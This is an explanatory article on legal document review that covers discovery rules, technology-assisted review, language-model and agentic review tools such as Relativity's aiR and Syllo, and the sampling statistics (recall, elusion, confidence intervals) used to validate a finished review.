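# Reliability and oversight of language models in legal document review

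## What legal document review is and how its accuracy is measured

Legal document review is the sorting of large document collections in lawsuits and investigations. Reviewers decide which documents matter to the case, which ones a party must hand over, and which ones it may withhold as confidential legal material. Lawyers once did all of this by reading. In the 2010s they began to use software that predicts how a lawyer would label a document. More recently they have started using large language models, which process and generate text and can label documents from written instructions. These tools attract interest because review is expensive. A 2012 survey by the RAND Institute for Civil Justice attributed about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents to review, 19% to processing and 8% to collection. Aron Ahmadia, Nathan Reff and colleagues cite these figures in the Journal of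 Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

### Why a party searches its own files

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern this stage, and Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint the relevant rules in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. Under Rule 34, the requesting party serves a written request describing the documents it wants, item by item or by category. The producing party normally has 30 days to respond and must search the files in its possession, custody or control. A request can cover any unprivileged matter that is relevant to either side's claims or defences, provided the effort is proportional to the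 needs of the case. To assess proportionality, judges weigh the importance of the issues, the sum in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

A party gathers the evidence against itself because, in practice, nobody else could. An employer's emails about a dismissal, for example, sit on the employer's servers, and the dismissed worker does not know which emails exist. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic justification in principle in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). It wrote that "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts" is essential to proper litigation, and so either party may compel the other to give up the facts it holds.

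*Hickman* also limits that duty. The plaintiff wanted statements that the tug owners' lawyer had taken from witnesses, and the Court refused to order their disclosure. It held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, did not cover them. The Court instead protected them to keep a lawyer's preparation for a case private, and required the other side to justify any intrusion. This second protection is called work product. Under today's Federal Rules, an opponent can overcome it by showing substantial need, but even then the judge must protect the lawyer's opinions and legal theories. Reviewers commonly label documents covered by either protection "privileged".

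The other basic label is "responsive". Lawyers often use it interchangeably with "relevant", but *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) distinguishes the two. A relevant document bears on the subject of the dispute, while a responsive one falls within the other side's request, so the party must produce it unless it is privileged. A badly drafted request can therefore leave a highly relevant document out of the production even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

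Investigations use the same techniques for a different audience. When a regulator demands documents, it may have views on how the company searches for them. The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, for example, had a model agreement for machine-learning review that covered only workflows in which training ends before the main review begins, as Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) noted in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. In an internal investigation, a company's lawyers search its files to find out what happened, and there is no requesting party. Most such investigations proceed under a claim of privilege, according to Mondaq's *The Attorney Client Privilege Post 2025 Federal Rules Amendments*. Speed often matters more than formality in these investigations, as McQuillen and McCann (2026) observe in *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, written for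 the Australian law firm MinterEllison. Because no opposing party can challenge the search, any check on its quality has to come from the investigators.

### From collection to production

Suppose a sales manager at a company accused of price-fixing emailed a colleague about "the usual arrangement" with a competitor. The company's lawyers first collect the email along with everything else in the mailboxes, shared drives and chat accounts of the people involved, whom lawyers call custodians. Software then extracts the text and metadata (dates, authors, file paths) and removes duplicates. Collections can be very large; in litigation over the sweetener aspartame, the defendants gathered the equivalent of 80 million pages.

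The next step is culling, in which the lawyers run a list of search terms and set aside, unread, every document that contains none of them. If the list includes "price increase" and "competitor" but the email uses neither phrase, it is excluded. Culling misses more relevant documents than lawyers tend to expect. In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack recount, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident. The searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of what they needed, but on average they had found 20%.

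Documents that remain after culling go to responsiveness review, where a person or a program compares each one with the requests and labels it as responsive or not. When people do this work, first-level reviewers, often lawyers on short contracts, label the documents and pass hard cases to senior lawyers. The first-level reviewers may also mark documents as confidential or tag them by issue.

Responsive documents then go through privilege review. If the sales manager had written to the company's lawyer to ask whether the arrangement was legal, the company could probably withhold that message. But a party that withholds a document must expressly claim the privilege and describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Parties usually do this in a privilege log, a list of the withheld documents. The rules do not require a log,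 as Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) explains, but since December 1, 2025, the parties have had to discuss at the start of discovery how they will make and describe such claims.

The remaining documents make up the production. The producing party delivers them in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form, and a lawyer signs the response after a reasonable inquiry. The requesting party receives the produced documents and the log, but not the discard set (the documents the review left out as not responsive), so it normally cannot see what the review missed.

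### Four ways of reviewing

In a linear review, people read every document left after culling, one by one. Senior lawyers typically recheck between 5% and 15% of each reviewer's work. The method can be explained without statistics, and for decades nobody had an alternative to compare it with. But it is slow. McQuillen and McCann estimate that a human reviewer reads 40 to 70 documents an hour, so a million documents would take roughly 14,000 to 25,000 working hours. Reviewers can still miss relevant documents, because they tire, misunderstand instructions and disagree with one another.

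Technology-assisted review, or TAR, extends human judgments about some documents to others that nobody has read. In its earlier form, which vendors call TAR 1.0, lawyers label a training set and a classifier learns the language patterns that go with each label. The lawyers also label a control set, which they keep out of the training, and compare the classifier's predictions with those labels. If the match is poor, they add training examples and repeat the comparison until more examples no longer improve it. The classifier is then frozen and scores the whole collection. People read the documents that score above a chosen cut-off, and the rest go into the discard set.

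In active learning, training continues throughout the review. Reviewers start with an initial batch, often 500 to 1,000 documents, and the classifier retrains on their decisions as they work. After each update it reorders the queue, usually putting the documents most likely to be responsive first. Some teams prefer to review the documents the classifier is least certain about, which may improve it faster. The team stops when new batches contain few responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that a group of responsive documents that scores low throughout may never reach a reviewer, so they advise also sampling from the bottom of the ranking during the review. Products of this type are called TAR 2.0 or continuous active learning.

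Language-model review needs no training set of labelled examples. A lawyer writes a prompt, which gives instructions on the background of the case and what counts as responsive, much like a manual for contract reviewers. The software submits each document to the model with the prompt and records a label or score, often with a short explanation and a quotation from the document. The lawyers compare these labels with their own on a sample, revise the prompt where the two differ, and then run the revised prompt on the whole collection. A model can get through thousands of documents in minutes. Ahmadia and colleagues treat the method as TAR with a new classification engine, since the test against human labels is the same as before. That is a fair description of the statistics, but people can read a far smaller share of the documents. In active learning a person normally reads every document counted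 as found, whereas a language model can label a whole collection when lawyers have read only the samples.

### Recall, precision, elusion and richness

The four methods all produce the same kind of label, so the same measures apply to each. These measures compare a review's labels with reference coding, the labels that a human, usually an expert on the case, gives the same documents. Many of the terms were used confusingly until *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) gave judges and lawyers common definitions.

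For example, a collection might contain 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are responsive. If a review labels 1,200 documents responsive and 800 of those labels are correct, it misses 200 responsive documents and wrongly includes 400 others. The remaining 8,800 documents form the discard set.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of all responsive documents that the review found | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |
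| Precision | Share of documents labelled responsive that are responsive | 800 ÷ 1,200 | 67% |
| Elusion | Share of the discard set that is in fact responsive | 200 ÷ 8,800 | 2.3% |
| Richness | Share of the whole collection that is responsive | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 | 10% |

Richness is a property of the collection and doesn't depend on how well the review went. Recall and precision measure the review itself, and raising one tends to lower the other. Labelling all 10,000 documents responsive would bring recall to 100% and precision down to 10%. Labelling only the most obvious documents responsive would raise precision and lower recall. Some studies combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 here. The share of labels that are correct is much less useful. It is 94% in this example, but a review that found no responsive documents would still score 90%, because nine documents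 in ten are not responsive.

Elusion can be misread in a similar way, because it is a share of the discard set, while recall is a share of the responsive documents. An elusion of 2.3% therefore does not mean that the review found 97.7% of the responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example of a million documents with a richness of 10%, in which an elusion of 5% corresponds to a recall of only 55%, because 5% of the discard set amounts to 45,000 of the 100,000 responsive documents. Low elusion becomes more misleading as richness falls. If only 100 of 10,000 documents were responsive, a review that discarded all 10,000 would have an elusion of 1% and a recall of zero. An opposing party can learn little from a low elusion figure unless it also knows the richness and the size of the discard set.

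Recall figures for the same review can also differ widely depending on which stages they cover. The 80% above refers to the 10,000 documents that entered the review. If search terms had already excluded 30% of the responsive documents in the original collection, the review would have found 80% of the remaining 70%, or 56%. Grossman and Cormack call this end-to-end recall, and estimate it by multiplying together the recall of every stage. If search terms, TAR and human reviewers each have 70% recall, the whole process finds only 34% of the responsive documents. They conclude that, cost aside, it is better for parties not to cull with search terms before TAR. Lewis and colleagues leave the reviewer's decision out of recall, counting a document as found once it has come up for review, even if the reviewer then labels it incorrectly.

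In a real case, nobody knows the total number of responsive documents, since the purpose of the review is to find them. Parties estimate the total from random samples, with a margin of error. None of the four measures weights documents by importance, so the email about the usual arrangement counts as much as a forwarded calendar invitation.

### Who bears each error

A missed document harms the requesting party, which may lose a claim because it never learned of the evidence. The producing party, which designs the search and decides when to stop, may benefit from the omission. The requesting party therefore often calls the production incomplete, and the producing party answers that its process was sound and proportionate. The rules set no minimum recall. McQuillen and McCann report that lawyers typically accept 80% to 85% recall as the point at which an active-learning review can stop, while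 Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed threshold and would vary the target with the stakes. In an internal investigation the incentives are better aligned, because the company that runs the search would itself be misled if a document were missed.

Over-inclusion burdens both sides. At 95% recall and 10% precision, a review selects nine non-responsive documents for every responsive one. The producing party pays to check the extra documents for privilege and may disclose business information that the other side didn't request. The requesting party then has to search through them to find the responsive documents.

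Errors about privilege cause a different kind of harm, which recall and precision for responsiveness do not measure. A single released email can show the opponent what the producing party's lawyers think of its case. Under the Federal Rules, the producing party can notify the recipient, which must then return, set aside or destroy the document and may not use it until the claim is resolved, but the recipient's lawyers may already have read it. A reviewer who labels too much as privileged harms the requesting party instead, because that party has only the description in the privilege log to help it contest the decision.

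## How a language model decides whether a document is responsive

A language model labels a document by generating a short structured answer to the lawyers' instructions. Relativity's aiR for Review, now called aiR Review, works this way. According to the company's mid-2025 help page, *aiR for Review*, the software submits documents one at a time, and the model retains nothing from one document to the next. The model must therefore label the sales manager's email about "the usual arrangement" without information about the forty other emails that may use the same phrase.

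### Extracting text and excluding files

Extracting the text is simple for an ordinary email, but a scanned letter needs character-recognition software, and a chart may yield little more than its axis labels. aiR's relevance analysis uses only the extracted text, so Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria* (2026) advises against using it on images, videos or spreadsheets with heavy formulas.

The team then removes the files that the tool cannot process. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in a test of aiR. The four authors, all at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in information law, used documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. They removed every file with no extracted text, and every file with less than 0.05 KB or more than 150 KB of it (roughly 50 characters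 and 25,000 words). This excluded about 6% of the documents. Few were emails or common attachments, but some were workpapers, a type of record specific to the client's industry.

Relativity has since raised the upper limit to 300 KB, but warns that many documents above 150 KB will produce errors and no result (*Creating an aiR Review project*, 2026). Someone still has to read the excluded files or search them another way. Otherwise they end up in the discard set without a person or model having examined them.

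### Turning the review manual into instructions

Law firms already give contract reviewers manuals that run from a few pages to dozens. *Beyond the Bar* (Yang et al., 2024) was the first study to use such a manual to guide a language model through a responsiveness review in a live matter. The study used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

aiR's instructions have two main parts. One summarises the case, with lists of people and their aliases, organisations and unusual terms. The other describes what makes a document relevant. Together they can take up at most 15,000 characters, so lawyers usually have to condense the manual. Relativity recommends only five to ten sentences on relevance, and tells users not to paste in the other side's request, because requests are often too long and complex to give good results. Users can also upload up to ten case documents, such as the complaint and the manual, and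 have a model draft the first version.

The model applies the lawyers' summary of the request instead of the request itself, so writing that summary involves legal judgment. If the summary leaves out a category of documents, the model may miss that category throughout the collection.

Much of the drafting consists of supplying facts that an outsider would not know. Relativity's *Best practices* (2026) notes that a model understands common slang but not a firm's internal jargon, and that it may need to be told that Dave goes by "Skip". It also advises users to leave out phrases such as "including but not limited to" and to put essential points in capitals. In the price-fixing example, the lawyers should explain what "the usual arrangement" meant, but they may be running the review to find that out.

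A case with many requests needs more than one set of criteria. In a matter described on Relativity's website, the review team sorted 46 requests into 10 prompts and had aiR score every document against each prompt separately. The team could then see that one prompt found nothing and another was far too broad, which a single relevance score would have hidden.

### Trial runs and corrections

Lawyers test the instructions on a small set of documents that people have already labelled. Relativity suggests 50 to 100 documents, of which 50% to 75% should be relevant. This gives the lawyers plenty of relevant documents to examine, but most collections contain a much smaller share of them, so the results do not show how accurate the full review will be. The lawyers revise the instructions until the model's decisions match the human labels well enough, then try the instructions on 50 new documents,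 since wording adjusted to fit one batch may not suit the next.

Keeling and colleagues went through two such rounds. They took their first instructions from the original review manual with minor changes and ran them on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two project managers from the original review then settled each conflict between aiR's label and the original reviewer's.

The first 50 documents produced six conflicts, and the managers sided with aiR in five. But aiR had also marked eight documents as borderline, and all eight proved non-responsive. The team concluded that aiR was relying too heavily on certain industry terms as signs that a document answered one of the subpoena's requests. They reworded the relevant sentence and added that certain industry concepts did not on their own make a document relevant.

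The second 50 documents produced ten conflicts, only four of which were resolved in aiR's favor, and another eight borderline documents. This time the team traced the problem to a single industry keyword and revised the instructions again. They then moved on to a control set of 1,600 documents, and they do not describe a third trial to test the final wording.

The increase from six conflicts to ten could easily be due to chance, since each round had only 50 documents, so it does not show that the first revision made things worse. Trials this small can expose a misunderstanding, but they give little evidence that a correction worked. The managers also reviewed only conflicts in these rounds, so they would have missed any document that both aiR and the original reviewer had labelled incorrectly.

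Before the full run, a team can check the instructions on a larger sample. Relativity's *aiR for Review prompt criteria validation* (2025) describes a built-in tool for this. The sample has to represent the documents the model will later label, as Ben Sexton of the legal services company JND told Relativity. Relativity advises teams to settle the document set early. If a new custodian's mailbox arrives after the trials, the team must decide whether it is similar enough to the existing documents to add, or needs its own samples and checks.

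### Scores and cut-offs

In the full run, aiR processes an average of 10,000 to 13,000 documents an hour, and one job can include up to 300,000. For each document, it returns a score and a predicted label. If it predicts that the document is relevant, it also provides a written rationale, a counter-argument listing assumptions or facts that could reverse the prediction, and up to five quoted passages. The software checks that each quotation appears in the document, but this does not establish that the passage supports the label. If it cannot find a quotation, it replaces the score with an error code.

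According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* (2026), aiR stores its predictions separately from the review's official coding decisions, and the lawyers can copy the predictions into the official fields in bulk once they are satisfied with the instructions. They may then be adopting labels for documents that nobody has read.

The table shows aiR's scale next to the results for the 1,600 control documents in Keeling and colleagues' test. Two lawyers who had led the original review provided the reference coding.

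| Score | Meaning | Documents with this score | Responsive documents among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Highly relevant: direct, strong evidence | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| 2 | Borderline: some content that might relate | 368 | 69 |
| 1 | Not relevant: no evidence found | 600 | 10 |
| 0 | Junk; since April 2026, also highly not relevant | 62 | 2 |
| -1 | Error: no analysis | 16 | 9 |

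If the party produces only documents that score 3 or more, it hands over 554 documents and leaves out 90 of the 559 responsive ones. With a cut-off of 2, it hands over 922 and, apart from the errors, leaves out only 12 responsive ones. Recall rises from 84% to 96%, but precision falls from 85% to 58%, because the lower cut-off adds more than four non-responsive documents for each additional responsive one. The party could also have people read the 368 borderline documents and produce only the responsive ones among them. The model's scores are the same in all three cases, so a claim about aiR's accuracy means little without the cut-off.

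Errors need separate treatment. A score of -1 means that aiR made no prediction, and 9 of the 16 documents with this score were responsive. A team that discards everything below the cut-off would lose such documents even though aiR never assessed their content. There were initially 26 errors, of which a second attempt cleared ten and a third cleared none. aiR attributed eight of the original errors to excessive length, although all eight documents were within the suggested limit.

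### What the extracted text leaves out

Some documents pass the size limits but lose their meaning when the software converts them to text. In Keeling and colleagues' test, the documents for one issue were largely spreadsheets and charts. Human reviewers had tagged 57 documents with that issue and aiR tagged 23, but they had only 13 in common. Checklists caused trouble because the extracted text did not show which boxes were ticked. aiR also seemed to have difficulty separating a template's standard wording from what an employee had filled in. After trying a sample of the workpapers, the team judged aiR ineffective for sorting them by issue and did not run it on the rest.

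Relativity now offers a separate analysis of image files, but only in custom projects. Custom projects limit each instruction to 1,000 characters and do not include the built-in check of instructions against human labels.

Attachments cause a different problem. Suppose the sales manager's email says only "Here it is, as discussed" and has a competitor's price list attached. A person who opens them together can see why they matter, but the model receives each one alone. Relativity's *Revising the prompt criteria* (2026) acknowledges that aiR cannot match a human label that depends on an attachment. Keeling and colleagues encountered this with the workpapers, which had cover pages created specifically to give reviewers context. aiR processed the covers as separate documents, so the team suggests merging the text of each cover and its document before the run.

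aiR also did not receive metadata such as dates. One issue in the test concerned only 2023, and aiR tagged 93 documents for it, of which 17 were correct. Filtering the collection by date first would probably have prevented many of these errors. More trial rounds would not have helped much, since no wording can supply a date that is missing from the text.

### Unclear instructions and shifting results

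Other errors come from the instructions. Relativity names missing context and ambiguous wording as the most common sources of confusion. A list of important terms can also cause errors, as the industry keywords did in Keeling and colleagues' trials. Lawyers include a term because it often appears in responsive documents, and the model then treats the term alone as enough to make a document responsive. Lawyers need to state in the instructions what else a document must contain.

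Contract reviewers who find a manual unclear can ask questions, and the original review in that matter had a log of questions and answers. aiR returns a label even when the instructions are unclear, and the lawyers may discover the ambiguity only if an affected document is in a sample.

The same document can also receive different scores when a team runs the same instructions twice. Relativity says that scores typically move between adjacent levels and that a jump from 4 to 1 is rare, but it gives no rates. A change from 4 to 3 does not affect the production under either cut-off discussed above, but a change from 1 to 2 adds a document if the cut-off is 2. A team should keep the scores from the run it used for the production, because a later run may not reproduce them.

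Changing the model can have larger effects. Relativity (2026) lists five OpenAI models that its aiR products use, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but does not specify which of them runs document review. It warns that an update may change the output even if the user's instructions stay the same. Updates may also reach regions at different times. In 2025 the company deployed a version of GPT-4o for reviews in the United States on June 16 and in Hong Kong and India on July 8.

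ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes a June 2026 test in which DecoverAI, a vendor of review software, ran nine models through the same two-step process on 100 documents, 27 of which were responsive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 58 documents responsive. DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 27, as implied by its precision and recall, which were both 0.815. This was a single run on a small set, and moving between two companies' models is a bigger change than most updates. But it shows that instructions tested with one model may select a very different set of documents with another. If an update arrives halfway through a review, the team needs to repeat its checks before combining the two halves. aiR's job records show which version of the tool processed each batch.

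### Training on labelled examples instead

If the definition of relevance changes, reviewers using active learning must provide new labels, while those using a language model only have to revise a sentence in the prompt and run the model again. The active-learning classifier also gives no reasons for its scores, so it is harder to find out why it misjudged a group of documents.

The two methods also spread human error differently. In *Gen AI TAR*, Neil Cameron, an analyst at Legal IT Insider, points out that when a reviewer wrongly labels a responsive document as non-responsive, active learning leaves the document out and also trains on the mistake. A language model with fixed instructions does not learn from that reviewer's labels, but a badly drafted sentence in its instructions can affect every document in the collection.

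The main advantage of a classifier is that its scores are fine-grained enough to rank the whole collection, so lawyers can stop wherever responsive documents become too rare to justify the cost of continuing. aiR, by contrast, gives hundreds of documents the same score. In Keeling and colleagues' test, no document scored 4, so the choice was effectively between producing 554 documents and 922, and the scores gave no basis for choosing among the additional 368.

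Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found the same limitation in a larger test that Redgrave had run on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. They identified only two workable cut-offs for aiR and "no principled way to choose between them". Their alternative was a classifier trained on 2,000 documents that first-level reviewers had labelled. It ranks the collection and estimates how many responsive documents a party would find at each cut-off. Cormack and Grossman devised this method, so they have a stake in the comparison, but the outputs clearly show that the classifier ranks documents while aiR sorts them into a handful of levels.

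A team using aiR can avoid part of the problem by scoring each issue separately and setting a different cut-off for each. Relativity also sells a classifier that teams can combine with aiR, but training it requires human labels again.

Language-model review also saves less labour than some comparisons suggest. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that the aiR workflow in the opioid test took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, against 1,123 hours for 24 people using active learning. But that team was labelling tens of thousands of documents. At the 40 to 70 documents an hour that McQuillen and McCann estimate, labelling 2,000 would take about 29 to 50 hours. That is much closer to 18 hours, and the difference would matter less in a larger collection because neither figure has to grow with the collection.

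### Systems that plan their own steps

aiR follows a fixed sequence, and people decide when to revise the instructions. An AI agent, as Relativity's *Agentic AI Toolkit* defines the term, plans and directs its own steps towards a goal that the user has set. Vendors now sell agents for document review, partly because a single set of instructions copes poorly with a complicated case. Tai, Chivers and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Document Review Is Transformative for Complex Litigation*, argue that a prompt covering ten issues can overload a model and make its labels less accurate, while separate prompts multiply the cost. Complex cases often involve 20 or 30 requests. The paper's contributors are staff and advisers of Syllo, which sells such an agent, and lawyers who have used it.

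Syllo's system divides the review among several models. Some plan the work and choose the next step, while others extract information from documents, check labels or resolve disagreements between models. The system gives straightforward documents to cheaper models and harder ones to more capable models. It also combines information from different documents, so in principle it could work out from one email what "the usual arrangement" meant and use that to label another. aiR cannot do this because it treats each document separately. In one commercial case, lawyers spent about three hours writing instructions for more than 25 issues, and Syllo's system then labelled over 100,000 documents without any trial rounds.

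Syllo reports estimated recall of at least 93% in its last ten completed responsiveness reviews. The law firms using the product tested its results, and Syllo published the figures alongside their endorsements, so this is not independent evidence. In one of Syllo's comparisons, its agent and a human team using active learning reviewed the same set of almost 16,000 documents. The agent did better, but the test did not compare it with one model given one set of instructions, so it cannot show whether the agent's extra planning and checking improved the result.

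Linking the steps also means that a mistake in one can carry into later ones. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated privilege review of synthetic documents by a GPT-4o agent. The first error came, on average, at about the third of eight steps.

Newer products give lawyers some control over this process. Reveal, another vendor, announced a suite of agents on August 24 (Reveal, 2026). Its *How AI Agents Are Moving eDiscovery Work Upstream from Scoping to Strategy* describes an agent that proposes a plan for a lawyer to approve before it starts a multi-step task. LawSites' *Casepoint Launches Casepoint IQ, an AI Framework Spanning Its Full Platform* (2026) reports that Casepoint launched a competing framework in September, which the company says logs every AI-driven decision and makes it traceable to its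 source. Approving a plan lets a lawyer stop an unsuitable search before it runs, and a log helps trace a wrong label to the step that caused it. Neither shows which labels are wrong, so lawyers still have to read a sample of the documents.

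## How a finished review is checked by sampling

Lawyers check a finished review by having someone relabel a random sample of the documents and comparing the new labels with the review's. Good results in earlier cases cannot replace this check. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, observe that a tool's good average performance is little comfort to a lawyer if the tool fails in the case at hand.

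The sample has to include discarded documents as well as those the review labelled responsive. In Blair and Maron's experiment, about 80% of the documents the searchers retrieved were relevant, but recall was only 20%. Anyone who examined only the retrieved documents would have thought the search had succeeded. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that this problem is general. Two collections could be identical except that in one of them every discarded document is responsive. A person who reads only the production would see the same documents in both cases, and so could not put any useful limit on what is missing.

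### Two ways to draw the sample

The most direct method is to have an expert label a sample of the whole collection and use the review's recall on that sample as the estimate. In Redgrave's opioid test, the expert labelled 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. According to Cormack and Grossman, aiR's estimated recall was 87.7% (64 of the 73), with borderline documents and errors counted as responsive. The 95% confidence interval was 77.9% to 94.2%, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The interval is wide because only the 73 responsive documents count towards recall.

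The other common method is to sample only the discard set. This gives an estimate of elusion, which lawyers can convert into recall if they also know the richness:

Recall = 1 − (elusion × size of discard set) ÷ (richness × size of collection)

The fraction is the number of responsive documents the review missed divided by the number of responsive documents in the whole collection. For the earlier example of 10,000 documents, the formula gives 1 − 200 ÷ 1,000, or 80%.

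The richness figure usually comes from a separate sample, often drawn at the start of the case, and the two estimates may conflict. If the estimate from the early sample is 6,000 responsive documents and the review then finds 6,700, dividing the second number by the first gives a recall of 112%. Lewis and colleagues criticise a common stopping method for this reason. Lewis, Gray and colleagues (2023) link the many competing formulas for recall to confusion over what counts as the review's prediction. Lawyers can avoid impossible results by also sampling the documents labelled responsive, to estimate how many are actually responsive. Recall is then the number found divided by the sum of the number found and the number missed, so it cannot exceed 100%.

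### A low-richness example

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example in which a large sample of the discarded documents establishes very little. Three of the authors have ties to Relativity, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

An initial sample suggests that 2% of 500,000 documents are responsive, or about 10,000. The review labels 8,500 documents responsive and discards the other 491,500. The lawyers sample 1,500 discarded documents and find 10 responsive ones, so elusion is 0.67%. At that rate, the full discard set contains about 3,300 responsive documents. The review therefore found about 6,700 of the 10,000, a recall of about 67%.

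But ten documents are too few for a precise estimate about half a million. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.35% to 1.2%, or from 1,720 to 5,900 missed documents, so the interval for recall is roughly 41% to 83%. The review could have found almost five times as many responsive documents as it missed, or fewer than it missed.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as known. If that total were estimated from a sample of 1,500 documents, 30 of them responsive, the true total could plausibly be 7,000 or 14,000. With 3,300 documents missed, recall would be 53% in the first case and 76% in the second, before allowing for any error in the elusion estimate.

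Sampling the 8,500 documents labelled responsive would help. If 79% of a sample of 400 proved responsive, the review would have found about 6,700 responsive documents, and recall would be between roughly 53% and 80%. Sampling the whole collection would also leave a wide range. A sample of 1,500 documents would contain about 30 responsive ones, and if the review had found 20 of those, the interval for recall would be 47% to 83%.

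Ahmadia and colleagues attribute the wide interval to low richness, not a lack of effort, and advise parties to report the interval alongside the estimate. That is fair to the producing party, but a party that reports 67% recall on this evidence may still have missed most of the responsive documents.

### Sample sizes and the rule of three

Lawyers often cite 385 documents as the sample needed to estimate recall within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that all 385 must be *responsive*. The number comes from the standard formula for a proportion *p*, 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.05², with *p* set at 50%, the value that requires the largest sample. If 2% of the collection is responsive, a sample of the whole collection would need about 19,250 documents to include 385 responsive ones. If the lawyers expect recall of about 80%, they need only 246 responsive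 documents, but they would still have to label about 12,300 documents to find them.

Ahmadia and colleagues also suggest samples of 1,000 to 3,000 documents or more when richness is below 10%. The lower figures are too small to meet the five-point target for recall. At 5% richness, even a sample of 3,000 would include only about 150 responsive documents, so an estimate of 80% recall would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

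Another popular sample size is about 2,400, which practitioners describe as having "a 2% margin of error". Grossman and Cormack explain that this margin is two percentage points of the whole collection. If only 2% of the documents are responsive, the margin is as large as the quantity being estimated. A more suitable calculation, based on 48 responsive documents in a sample of 2,400, gives an interval of 1.48% to 2.65% for richness. Lawyers can calculate that interval only after labelling the sample, because it depends on how many responsive documents the sample contains.

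Grossman and Cormack propose sampling 2,400 documents, divided by what happened to each one during the review. They would sample 400 documents chosen for production, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded before anyone read them. If search terms had already removed documents, they would sample another 1,600 of those. This design covers every stage at which a responsive document could have been lost, and the separate results help show where losses occurred. A language-model review with no human second look would have no human-rejected documents to sample.

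A sample of 1,600 excluded documents may well contain no responsive ones. Lawyers can then use the rule of three, which says with 95% confidence that elusion, the share of all excluded documents that are responsive, is at most about 3 divided by the sample size. If elusion is *p*, the chance that *n* random documents include no responsive ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. If a sample of 150 contains no responsive documents, the upper limit on elusion is therefore about 2%, and for a sample of 300 it is about 1%.

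Finding no responsive documents in a sample of the discard set does not show that recall is 100%, although a careless reviewer can report it that way. In the example of 500,000 documents, a sample of 300 with no responsive documents would be consistent with about 4,900 missed ones, almost half of all the responsive documents. For the same reason, a court order that caps elusion at 1% guarantees little about recall if richness is only 2%.

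Lawyers cannot get around this limit by choosing documents more cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid check requires reading a minimum number of discarded documents, roughly proportional to the size of the discard set divided by the number of missed documents to be ruled out. To rule out 500 missed documents among 491,500 with 95% confidence, lawyers would need a random sample of about 2,950 with no responsive documents in it. To rule out a single missed document with the same confidence, they would have to read 95% of the discard set.

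### What makes a sample sound

These calculations assume that the sample is random, that its labels are correct, and that nobody used it to build the review. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that documents used to train a classifier or tune a prompt give an optimistic estimate, because the lawyers have already adjusted the system to handle them. The 50 to 100 documents from the trial runs therefore cannot be used for the final check. The article also cites the *TAR 1 Reference Model* (2024) for the rule that the person who writes the prompt should not label the control documents or learn what is in them.

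The person labelling the sample should also be independent of the reviewers being tested. In the opioid test, the human team's recall was 64.4% when measured against the expert's labels. If the team had labelled the sample itself, it would have measured its recall at close to 100%, because the production consisted of documents it had accepted. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, write that litigants often break this rule by using the same decisions to train the system, decide when to stop and measure the result.

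The labelling should also be blind, so that the person doing it does not know how the review classified each document. Someone who knows that a document was discarded may be more inclined to agree with that decision. A sample drawn only from the discard set cannot be blind, because every document in it was discarded. Grossman and Cormack solve this by shuffling discarded and produced documents together before the expert sees them.

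Ahmadia and colleagues recommend following the blind pass with a second look at every document on which the expert and the review disagree. The expert can then correct genuine mistakes, and the team logs every change. This is reasonable, but the second look can only bring the expert's labels closer to the review's, because nobody rechecks the documents on which they agreed. A few changes can also have a large effect on estimated recall. In the low-richness example, it would rise from 67% to 80% if the expert changed 4 of the 10 missed documents to non-responsive. Anyone relying on the result should therefore see the recall estimates from before and after the second look, as well as the log.

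Many reviews combine methods, such as using a language model for most emails and human reviewers for the spreadsheets. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend taking one random sample at the end that covers every method, because the court and the opposing party will judge the production as a whole. Separate checks of each method are optional. A small group of documents, such as one custodian's chat messages, may contribute only a handful to the sample, so a team that suspects a problem there should sample that group separately.

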